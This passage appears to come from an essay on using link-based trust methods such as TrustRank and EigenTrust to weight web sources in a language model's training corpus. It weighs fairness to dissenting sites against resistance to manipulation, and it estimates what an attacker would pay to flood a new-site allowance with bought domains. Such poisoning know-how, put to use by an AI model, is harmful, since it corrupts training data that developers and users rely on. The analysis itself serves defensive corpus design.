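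Links can also make a dissenting site hard to distinguish from a fake one. If linking to a banned newspaper is dangerous in its own country, local sites will avoid doing so, and the newspaper will depend on links from abroad. Its position in the link graph will then be much like that of a foreign influence operation, with many pages and few local links. Gyöngyi and colleagues similarly note that when a group of sites link to one another repeatedly, it is hard to tell whether the links reflect a useful relationship or a scheme to raise rankings.

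The later paper *Topical TrustRank* argues that TrustRank favours large communities and that its seeds may not cover all subjects. It therefore sorts the seeds by topic, calculates a separate trust score for each topic and combines the scores. In its tests, this removed up to 43% more spam from the top-ranked sites than TrustRank did. A developer could group seeds by language in the same way and give each language a fixed share of trust, but someone who reads the language would still have to choose its seeds.

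*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* does not rely on shared seeds. Its protocol lets honest users deal reliably with one another while limiting the damage from each malicious user. This guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. Each user acts on their own recommendations, so nobody has to decide which group is right. But a pretrained model has one set of parameters, so its developer must choose a single weighting of the training text. A chatbot that searches the web could come closer to the original idea by ranking sources from seeds that each user chooses, but people might then see only sources they already agree with.

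New sites would need an allowance like EigenTrust's 10%. Suppose a developer reserves a tenth of the corpus for sites that no trusted site links to, and that pool contains 13 million honest sites, as in AltaVista's index. An attacker who adds 10,000 domains at \$12 each pays \$120,000 for 0.08% of the pool, or 0.008% of the corpus. Flooding is much harder here than in a small file-sharing network. But on a subject that only a few dozen honest pages discuss, the attacker's pages could still outnumber them many times over.

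The developer would also have to decide whether to publish the list of seeds. Kamvar and colleagues note that in EigenTrust nobody else needs to know who the pre-trusted peers are. Keeping the list secret makes it harder for an attacker to seek links close to the seeds, which Viswanath and colleagues found to be the more effective strategy. But the owner of an honest site with a low score could not then find out why, or argue that the seeds were badly chosen.
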